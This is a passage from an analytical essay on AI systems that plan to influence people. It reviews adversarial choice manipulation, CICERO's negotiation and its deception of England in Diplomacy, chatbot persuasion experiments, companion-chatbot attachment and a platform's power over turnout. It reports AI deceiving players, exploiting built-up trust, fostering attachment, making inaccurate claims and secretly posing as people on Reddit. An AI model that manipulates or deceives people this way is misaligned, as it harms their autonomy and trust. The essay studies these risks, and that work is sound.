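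| Task | What the adversary controlled | Its goal | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, over and over, and see a smiling or sad face | Which choices would earn a smile, with exactly 25 smiles assigned to each square | Make people prefer one square | They chose it 70% of the time, against 50% for no preference |
| Press a key for a common symbol but not for a rare one | The order of the 350 symbols | Cause mistakes | 11.7 mistakes on average, against 9.5 in random order |
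| Invest money with a partner for ten rounds | How much the partner paid back | Earn as much as possible or, in another version, equalise earnings | Both versions did better at their goal than random repayments |

In the first task, the adversary used the imitation network, which updated after every move, to track each person's choices. It assigned smiles to the target square when the person was likely to choose it. It assigned smiles to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one, so the person missed most of them. In a simulation of someone who tended to return to the target after trying the other square without reward, the adversary placed a smile on the other square just after each such try.

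The investment task required more patience. In each round the person received 20 units and could pass some to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. The profit-seeking version repaid generously at first, even when an investment was small, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It gave up money early to build trust it could exploit later, much as the recommender in the worked example gave up clicks. The version that aimed for equal earnings also began by building trust, so the same method can serve a goal most people would consider fair.

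In the symbol task, the adversary had to plan the whole order of symbols in advance, without feedback on how a particular person was doing. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people did not become alert. This order caused about two extra mistakes in 350 trials. The effect was smaller than in the squares task, but that does not prove that feedback explains the difference, because the tasks were so unlike each other.

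The experiments were highly artificial. Nobody has a reason to care which square they click, and the adversary controlled all the feedback people received. Dezfouli and colleagues measured behaviour during a short session, so they did not test whether any preference lasted. They also compared the adversaries with chance or random behaviour rather than with a short-sighted adversary, so it is unclear how much looking ahead contributed.

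A good model of the person clearly mattered, though. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm produced the target choice only 58 per cent of the time when used on the researchers' imitation of people. One trained against the imitation itself reached 76 per cent, which fell to 70 with real people, possibly because the participants came from a different group. The drop could be much larger for a planner that pushes people into unfamiliar situations, and the researchers suggest retraining the imitation on the new responses and repeating the process.

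### Planning joined to negotiation

The tasks with squares and smiles don't involve language, but the board game Diplomacy depends on it. Seven players compete for territory in Europe before the First World War. They negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once, and no promise is binding. In 2022 Meta's research team presented CICERO, a program that plays the game by combining a language model with a planner.

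Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained the language model on 40,408 online games containing nearly 13 million messages between human players. During a game, CICERO predicts what every player will do, given the board and its conversations with them. The planner assumes that player *i* chooses a policy π that maximises

expected result of π − λ × (distance between π and τ)

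where τ is what the records suggest a human player would do after such a conversation, and λ sets how much weight human habit gets. With a large λ, the prediction stays close to ordinary human play. With a small one, it assumes that the player will do whatever benefits them most. Predictions based on imitation alone were unreliable, since a model could learn accidental links between what players say and what they do. Training by self-play alone was no better, because earlier programs trained that way played in a manner that human allies could not work with.

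CICERO then chooses its own move. From the moves that the player it is talking to might plausibly make, it also picks the one that would help CICERO most. The language model drafts messages consistent with both moves. Before sending one, CICERO estimates how the other players would act after reading each draft, looking only one message ahead, and discards drafts that would leave it worse off.

CICERO also replans whenever it sends or receives a message. In one published example, it plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, CICERO predicts with 85 per cent confidence that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts an attack with about 90 per cent confidence and keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees but asks France to abandon two territories, CICERO withdraws its fleet but leaves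 its armies in place, because giving up both territories would leave it too exposed.

CICERO averaged a score of 25.8 per cent over 40 games in an online league, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents, none of whom identified it as a machine during play. But it reasoned about conversation only in terms of the current turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that it did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. It was therefore a weaker planner of influence than its results suggest.

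An independent test found that influence was not CICERO's main strength. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games in which CICERO programs played against two to four people. CICERO won 20 of them. People entered their intended moves before negotiating, and a player counted as persuaded if they dropped their plan and adopted someone else's suggestion. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, and CICERO in 10.9 per cent. These players knew machines were playing and became fairly good at spotting them, so distrust may account for part of the gap.

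In a further 180 games between copies of CICERO, sending the most useful kind of message gained a player an estimated 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than sending random messages. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. CICERO therefore seems to have won mostly by moving its pieces well. A feed can get results only through what people do, so CICERO's victories are weaker evidence about feeds than they first appear.

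Replanning also makes promises unreliable. Bakhtin and colleagues designed CICERO to be largely honest, in that its messages describe what it intends at the time. If its plan changes later, it can break a promise that was sincere when made. *AI Deception* (2023) describes a deception that replanning does not explain. CICERO, playing France, first conspired with Germany to trick England. Once England believed that CICERO was protecting the North Sea, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Wongkamjan and colleagues nevertheless detected fewer broken commitments from CICERO than from people: 0.76 per cent of its messages to people, against 1.5 per cent of messages between people. About half of the broken commitments their detector flagged were false positives, so these rates are rough.

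Another Diplomacy program, Diplodocus, plays a version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, recalls that Diplodocus repeatedly succeeded with strategies that experienced players avoid. For example, it built up a navy as Germany, which people traditionally play as a land power. An AI that plans how to influence people might likewise find approaches that no human persuader uses, and these would be harder to anticipate.

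General language models can now play the full game too. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any of them take part without the human game records and specialised components that CICERO needed. How well they negotiate is less clear. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found that language models used a different mix of tactics from people. Further training on human messages brought them closer, but that doesn't show they can change people's minds. In games between people, discussing specific moves correlated most strongly with gaining territory (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These tactics may not have caused the gains, since players who are already doing well may have more to discuss.

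### What companies have put into use

Companies have given their recommenders longer horizons without adding most of this. YouTube's engineers have used reinforcement learning to train a recommender that counts later viewing as well as the next click, and Facebook has tried the same method for deciding which notifications to send. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has trained a ranker to bring users back to the app sooner. Researchers at Spotify have worked on recommending podcasts based on how much people listen to them over the following weeks.

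These objectives count delayed results, so they can create the influence incentive described earlier. But a ranker with such an objective need not plan, and it targets a measure of use rather than a particular belief or hobby. If people come back more often, the ranker may have changed their tastes or just found more of what they like. Company experiments on retention do not distinguish between these explanations.

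Recommenders built on language models plan more explicitly, but mostly about their own work. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of research on such systems, describes models that decide how to update a user's profile, which of several requirements to satisfy first when ranking, and how to find and fix weaknesses in the recommendation software. A model that did the last of these by proposing and testing new versions of a ranker would speed up the outer loop that companies already run. The model could end up selecting for changes in users without planning them.

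Some researchers ask language models to plan the user's path. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) gives a model the user's history, some demographic facts and a target item, and tells it to connect the history to the target through closely related items without recommending the target straight away. Hou and colleagues consider such planners too expensive for industrial use. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (2024) proposes showing the target item to the user's contacts instead of the user.

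### Would a recommender ever learn to plan?

Sceptics doubt that training on clicks could produce a general planner. A platform's records contain titles, sources and viewing times, and a model can predict clicks from surface patterns in them without representing much of the world that produced them. Skill at planning in that world would not improve its predictions until the model was already very capable, so training does little to start developing that skill. The engineers aren't trying to build a general planner either, so they have no reason to keep adding computing power once it stops improving the predictions.

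This is a good argument that today's rankers are unlikely to learn to plan by themselves. It does not apply if a company runs the feed with a model that learned to plan elsewhere. Such a model would get its general knowledge of people from text rather than clicks, and would need the platform's records only to learn about particular users. CICERO had a similar division on a small scale, with a language model first trained on internet text and a planner that Meta trained separately.

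Computing time is a more practical obstacle, because a platform has to fill a feed in a fraction of a second for an enormous number of people. But a planner could set a direction for each user once a week and leave the choice of individual posts to a fast ranker. Hou and colleagues suggest another way around the problem. They did the slow search during training, and the finished system is a small network that produces a path directly.

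It is uncertain how long a plan current models could carry out. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These tasks are mainly software work, where a program can usually check the result within minutes, and do not test influence over people.

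The estimate also measures hours of work, not calendar time. Guiding someone to a new hobby might take a planner a few minutes of computation a week for a year, well under 16 hours in total. The task is difficult because feedback is slow. A programmer who makes a mistake can run the code again, but the effects of misjudging a person in March may not show until autumn, when the person, their friends and the news will all have changed.

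## Persuasion by conversation and generated content

A planner that can write and converse, instead of only choosing posts, gets some of its feedback within seconds, because people often say why they doubt an argument. If it also remembers past conversations, it can drop an argument that failed earlier and return to a worry the person mentioned months ago. Researchers have run very large experiments on writing and conversing, but nearly all involved short conversations with a stranger, so there is much less evidence about the effects of memory.

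### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading chatbots with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. A program randomly assigned participants to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation with a chatbot about a neutral subject, without telling them whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to argue with facts and evidence.

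The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also included canvassers who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
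|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on average. (The lead in the last row was measured within one experiment, so that row adds up to slightly more.) Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people.

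43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance.

### The advantage of volume

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

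Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of checkable claims it makes, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under the restriction. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims correlated with persuasive effect, accounting for 89 per cent of the variation. But the restriction also changed length and speed together, so the experiment does not show exactly which aspect of the AI's output matters.

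It also leaves open why volume persuades. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A long list may also be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. If so, a system with a good enough user model could present only that argument, and the limit on length would reduce its persuasiveness much less.

People in these conversations can hardly inspect the reasons they are given, even though nothing is hidden from them and the exchange looks like rational persuasion. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, they get a new one every 23 seconds, far more than anyone could check. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, and false claims were correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

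The advantage probably also depends on the medium. People read quickly, so even a long reply takes them little time. A short video takes the same time to watch whoever made it, so a system that had to persuade through clips in a feed might not be able to use its speed. The experiment also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which a campaign worker could do in practice.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but the difference was 14 pence, out of money that participants had just received. Linch argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals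 in lab settings* (Forethought, 2026) that such small sums may not tell us much about real decisions to donate. The experiment does show that the effect extends beyond answers to survey questions.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In an earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues looked for the sources of this ability. They had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models.

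Reading one short message had about two thirds of the persuasive effect of a conversation with the same model. A single 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved them 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. A system that only wrote posts for a feed could keep much of the persuasive effect of a conversation if people read the posts to the end.

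Larger models were more persuasive. Every tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, although there was no reliable gain among models that AI companies had refined with their own methods. Later training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They fitted a second model to 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's belief most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, and it made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that companies had already refined, the gain was only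 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

This procedure is a very short form of the search that planners perform. It compares single replies, so it would not favor a dull opening question whose answer would be useful four turns later. Planning a whole conversation, or a series of them, could produce a larger gain, but this study did not measure that.

Each model also received one of eight instructions about strategy. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some more psychological approaches did worse than the plain instruction, including *moral reframing*, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and *deep canvassing*, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. These results suggest that the models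 of 2025 persuaded people mainly by giving them information. They are weaker evidence about what a more skilled persuader could achieve with psychology, because a model told to use a technique may not be good at it.

The information was often wrong. In fact-checking, 81 per cent of all claims were rated accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was only 62 per cent accurate when told to use information, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of producing more claims. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A developer who rewarded persuasion alone would probably get a less accurate system, even if false claims did not make it more persuasive.

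The researchers estimate that combining the best model, instruction, training and personal data would move opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

### The small gain from personalisation

A system that planned over human psychology would presumably treat different people differently. In the *Science* study, personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and explanation of it, and in some versions also trained them on nine other facts, such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point.

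Earlier studies of written messages had similar results on tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored political messages and its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their result on interaction conflicts with the *Science* study, which had far more participants and found a clear benefit from conversation.

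One reading is that people respond to political arguments in much the same way, so there is little to gain from tailoring them. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards this view. If they are right, this limits any planner, because even a perfect user model would not help it exploit differences between people that do not exist.

But the experiments compared personalised conversations with conversations that were already partly personal, because a model without any prior information could still read the participant's replies and answer their objections. The extra data were also limited compared with what a platform holds, and the 56,283 conversations covered 707 issues, or about 80 per issue. Detecting which argument suits whom can take tens of thousands of people per message, so a model could learn little about this from 80 conversations. The small gain is good evidence of what a demographic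 profile adds to a 2025 chatbot, but we can infer little from it about a system that had tested arguments on millions of people.

### Moving voters

People are harder to persuade on subjects they have thought about for years. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 citizens talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

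Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In conversations about policy, the chatbots for Harris moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points, and those for Trump moved Harris supporters 2.3 points. Most people can warm slightly to a candidate and still vote against them, so a move of 3 points does not mean that 3 per cent of voters switched sides. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertising.

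In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects exceeded 10 points. We would expect that difference if people are more open to new information on unfamiliar questions. It also means the 13 points in the experiments on British policy are a poor guide to how far an AI could shift someone's party or religion.

As in the British experiments, factual material was among the best predictors of persuasion. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones across the three countries.

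### How long the change lasts

A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained in the *Science* study, and about a third of the effect on American voters remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers and newer models five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared for both.

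A single conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect. A system that talks to the same person repeatedly could change their views much more, depending on how the effects fade. Suppose that a conversation moves someone 10 points and that 40 per cent of any change survives each month. If the effects add up, the shift measured right after each monthly conversation would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. Suppose instead that most of the change fades quickly but 1.5 points are permanent, which fits the later follow-up better. Twelve conversations would then leave a lasting shift of 18 points, and more conversations would add to it.

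Neither calculation is a forecast. Someone who has already heard the best arguments may not be persuaded further by hearing them again, or may begin to resent the subject. The six months of altered feeds described earlier produced no steady build-up of opinion, although they involved no conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

### Long relationships

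Repeated contact can also change how someone regards the persuader. The debaters and chatbots in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. Millions of people have such a relationship, or something close to it, with a chatbot. People use *companion* chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI's characters, mainly for company.

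*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers assigned people to three weeks of either Replika or a control activity. The paper cites evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form, so a 14-minute experiment is too short to capture it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a randomised study in which some participants used a chatbot for a month. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that it either sought a relationship with the user or avoided one. People felt better when talking to the relationship-seeking version, by 2.5 percentage points on average. That benefit shrank by about 0.12 points with each session, and using this version for a month did not improve their well-being. They stayed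 attached to the chatbot even as they enjoyed it less.

An objective that counts return visits would reward that outcome, because attached users come back whether or not they still benefit, much like the user in the narrow state of the earlier worked example. But the researchers chose the relationship-seeking behaviour, so the study does not show that training on engagement would produce it.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. But the study did not randomly assign chatbot use, and people may turn to a chatbot because their friendships are failing. The researchers adjusted for the large number of users who dropped out, but that adjustment depends on assumptions about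 why they left.

These studies measured mood, attachment and social life, but not whether attached users are easier to persuade, which is what a planner would need. They probably are, since people generally give more weight to advice from someone they trust. Attached users also reveal more. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that runs campaign chatbots, told CBS News about a voter who texted one of its bots for at least half an hour and then described coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone. The partner has a commercial interest in telling this story, but a click history would not contain a disclosure like hers.

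### Outside the laboratory

Felix Simon, who studies AI and society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that we may not see the effects of AI's persuasiveness in elections, because getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. In experiments, researchers pay participants to read what the chatbot writes. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but far too small to transform politics.

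In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the case more strongly, using the American midterm elections of November 2026. One of his main examples is a campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of voters texted by a chatbot responded. The figure comes from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 people had a conversation with the bot. Tadepalli adds that only 10 to 20 per cent of those who responded stayed for an hour or more, but in the CBS report that range is Vector Political's general claim about its own work and does not describe Parsi's campaign.

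Larger totals suggest that Parsi's result was fairly typical. Wisconsin Public Radio reported on a chatbot that texted undecided voters before a state Supreme Court election.

| Sender | Texts sent or voters texted | Conversations or replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 texts | about 400 | 1.7% |
| Vector Political, several campaigns | over 3 million texts | over 35,000 | about 1.2% |
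| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | over 1.1 million voters | over 10,000 | about 0.9% |

In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Vector Political claims that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, but the totals it gave in the same interview work out at about 1 per cent. Some voters may have received several texts, which would explain part of the gap.

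If 1.7 per cent of voters who receive a text go on to have a conversation that moves them 3 points towards a candidate, the average shift among all recipients is 0.05 points. A month later, with a third of the effect left, the average is less than 0.02 points, which is too small to detect in an election result.

For the same reason, Tadepalli's argument from the election results is weaker than his argument from the reply rates. He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans, and that polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This counts against the advertisements having had a large effect. But an advertisement is not a conversation, and too many other things affect an election for a polling error to measure the effect of any one of them.

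Influence operations by foreign governments have also attracted little interest. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had the model write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations date from 2024 or earlier, and companies can only report the ones they catch, so successful ones may be missing from the report. Still, using a language model clearly did not bring these operators an audience.

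Linch describes an experiment outside the laboratory in which researchers from Zurich secretly had GPT-4o take part in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness, sometimes while posing as people such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. This fits Simon's explanation, because the forum's members had asked for counterarguments and the experiment therefore avoided the problem of attention almost entirely. Linch nevertheless gives the general lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments, and judges current AI to be better than the average person but worse than the average professional at persuasion in a broad sense.

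The reply rates are also weak evidence about what AI could do to win attention. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and that the AI takes over once someone replies. The low rates therefore reflect how people respond to campaign texts as much as how they respond to chatbots. People may also react differently to AI before and after they start listening. In DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*, an Ohio candidate recalls that when an AI system called almost 1,000 voters in 2024, nearly all hung up within seconds of hearing that it was an AI. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive to those who read it.

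### Systems that already have an audience

Tadepalli explicitly sets aside an AI that controls a platform and could manipulate its recommendations. The main obstacle he describes, getting people to answer a text, is much smaller for such a system because users open the app on their own many times a day.

The same is true of a general assistant. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, some of them about politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a California voter who asked Claude how to keep one candidate for mayor of Los Angeles out of the top two, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent. She had asked for the advice, so the company wasn't trying to persuade her, but she gave the chatbot the kind of attention that campaigns pay for and fail to get. Some vendors are trying to create a similar habit. One told Deseret News (2026) that anyone who receives a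 text from its chatbot can write back at any time until the campaign ends.

In the calculation above, the average shift was 0.05 points because so few people answered. If an assistant had an equally persuasive conversation with every user, the average shift would be 3 points, about sixty times as much.

The comparison overstates what the assistant could do, because having an audience does not guarantee its full attention. People scroll past most of what a feed shows them, and few would stop for 14 minutes of argument about housing policy. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a spreadsheet does not want a political discussion, and a company whose assistant kept starting one would lose customers to its rivals. A persuasive system would therefore have to work in small amounts, within answers to questions that people had asked anyway. The experiments on single conversations, in which the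 AI argued openly for one side, are a poor guide to how much that would achieve.

A system with both a feed and a chatbot could avoid some of these limits. The feed could show posts on a subject and record who lingered on them, and the chatbot could discuss the subject with those people when they asked. Each conversation would improve the user model, which could then guide the feed. X already has both a feed and a chatbot, Grok, which people summon into political arguments, but that doesn't mean anyone has combined them for this purpose.

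This combination is untested. The persuasion experiments had attentive participants but no feed and almost no memory, the companion studies had long relationships without an attempt to persuade, and the feed experiments had neither conversation nor generated posts. A realistic test would have to spend months trying to change people's beliefs without telling them exactly how, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve it. A company could run something close to it as an ordinary product test, measuring success by return visits, and might never check whether its users' beliefs had changed.

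## From individuals to whole populations

How far a system moves a whole population depends on how many people it reaches, how much it moves each of them, how long the change lasts and whether it spreads to others. A rough formula is

average shift = share reached × effect on each person reached × share that lasts × (1 + spread)

where spread is the change in other people for each unit of change in those reached directly.

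### Reach and persistence

Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If only 1.7 per cent of the people it texts reply, as in the West Virginia campaign, the average shift across everyone targeted is 0.17 points. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise that to 0.34, while getting everyone to reply to the original would raise it to 10. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the same is true of online content, because widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

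A feed, by contrast, reaches nearly all its users but moves each of them very little. Suppose it pushes everyone's opinion by 0.1 points a week, and a share *s* of the accumulated shift remains after each week. The shift measured right after each push then approaches 0.1 / (1 − *s*) points.

| Share of the shift that survives each week | Shift settles at | Time to reach 90% of that |
|---|---|---|
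| 99% | 10 points | 229 weeks |
| 95% | 2 points | 45 weeks |
| 80% | 0.5 points | 10 weeks |
| 50% | 0.2 points | 3 weeks |

If half the shift disappears each week, the feed can push for decades without moving anyone by more than 0.2 points. Whether small pushes matter therefore depends on how long their effects last. If 95 per cent of the shift survives each week, a seven-week study would detect at most about 30 per cent of the eventual shift.

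The chatbot experiments give some idea of which row is realistic. The share of GPT-4o's effect left after a month implies that about 80 per cent lasts from one week to the next, while the follow-up about ten months after the later experiments implies 96 per cent. If the effect on opinions fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards, no single row is right.

Evidence on ordinary media is thinner. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of a short partisan article or video clip can last up to a week. By the paper's estimate, an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect a build-up from repeated exposure, but a platform has enough users to run one.

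### Facebook's voting experiments

The best-known measurement of spread comes from the US congressional elections of 2 November 2010. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss et al., 2012) describes how Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a reminder to vote at the top of their feeds, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had pressed the button. Another 611,000 users saw the reminder without the faces, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

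The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw the message with faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw nothing. The message without faces had no detectable effect. Each close friend who saw the message with faces also raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.22 points, while other Facebook friends made no detectable difference.

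Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout, in percentage points | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Effect of each close friend who saw the message | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Close friends per person | about 10 | about 5 |
| Estimated extra votes from the direct effect | 60,000 | 90,000 |
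| Estimated extra votes through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

By these estimates, each voter the message directly mobilised led two to five others to vote, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the direct effect in 2012 runs from 0.03 to 0.44, and the effect of friends in 2010 was only slightly larger than chance could have produced. The two studies also defined close friends differently. The totals leave out users whom the researchers could not match to voting records, so the true numbers may be higher.

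Voting is unusually easy to encourage with this kind of reminder, because most people already approve of it and the effect has to last only until the polls close. The experiments did not test whether a message could change whom people vote for, but a platform could affect a close election through turnout alone. The 340,000 extra votes in 2010 amounted to only 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population, but George Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Had the extra votes been spread across the states by population, about 20,000 would have been in Florida. A company could decide an election that close by showing the reminder only to one party's supporters.

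### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a general measure of how far a platform can move the people who use it. For each person *u*, let z(*u*) be some fact about them under the present system, such as how many minutes of political video they watch each week, and let z_f(*u*) be the same fact if the platform took action *f* instead. Performative power is

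P = the largest value, over all available actions *f*, of the average over users of E[distance between z(*u*) and z_f(*u*)]

Because the formula uses distances, opposite changes do not cancel out. If an action made half the users watch ten more minutes of politics and the other half ten fewer, average viewing time would not change, but the platform's performative power would be at least ten minutes.

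Testing a single action is enough to give a minimum for P. Hardt and colleagues use a study of search advertising in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its chance of a click by 0.0048, from about 0.023. The search engine could therefore raise clicks on an advertisement by about 21 per cent just by reordering the page. By the same reasoning, the experiment on X gives a minimum of 0.12 standard deviations for opinions on policy and current events, among people who had been using the chronological feed.

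Performative power also limits how much a firm can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues compare two ways to reduce prediction errors: fitting a model to people as they are, and choosing a model that makes people more predictable. They prove that the second can reduce errors by at most 4 × L × P more than the first, where L is how sensitive the errors are to changes in people and P is the firm's performative power. A firm with little performative power therefore gains almost nothing by steering. If a more capable system found more effective actions, P would rise, and so would this limit.

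In one theoretical model, people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a firm. The firm has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each user, but its power is limited by how much better its service is than the next best option.

Performative power does not measure harm, since a platform that persuaded everyone to walk more would score highly. Its definition covers one action at one point in time, so measuring a planner's power would mean treating a sequence of influences as a single action. The method Hardt and colleagues use for search advertising also assumes that what one person sees does not affect anyone else, so it leaves out the person-to-person spread that accounted for most of the effect in Facebook's results.

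### Choosing whom to reach first

A planner that knows who is close to whom can start with the people most likely to spread a change to others. By the 2012 estimates, showing the voting message to 100 people with five close friends each would produce 0.24 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.74 extra votes, compared with 2.24 for 100 people with 20 close friends each. This assumes that popular people influence each friend as much as other people do, which may not be true.

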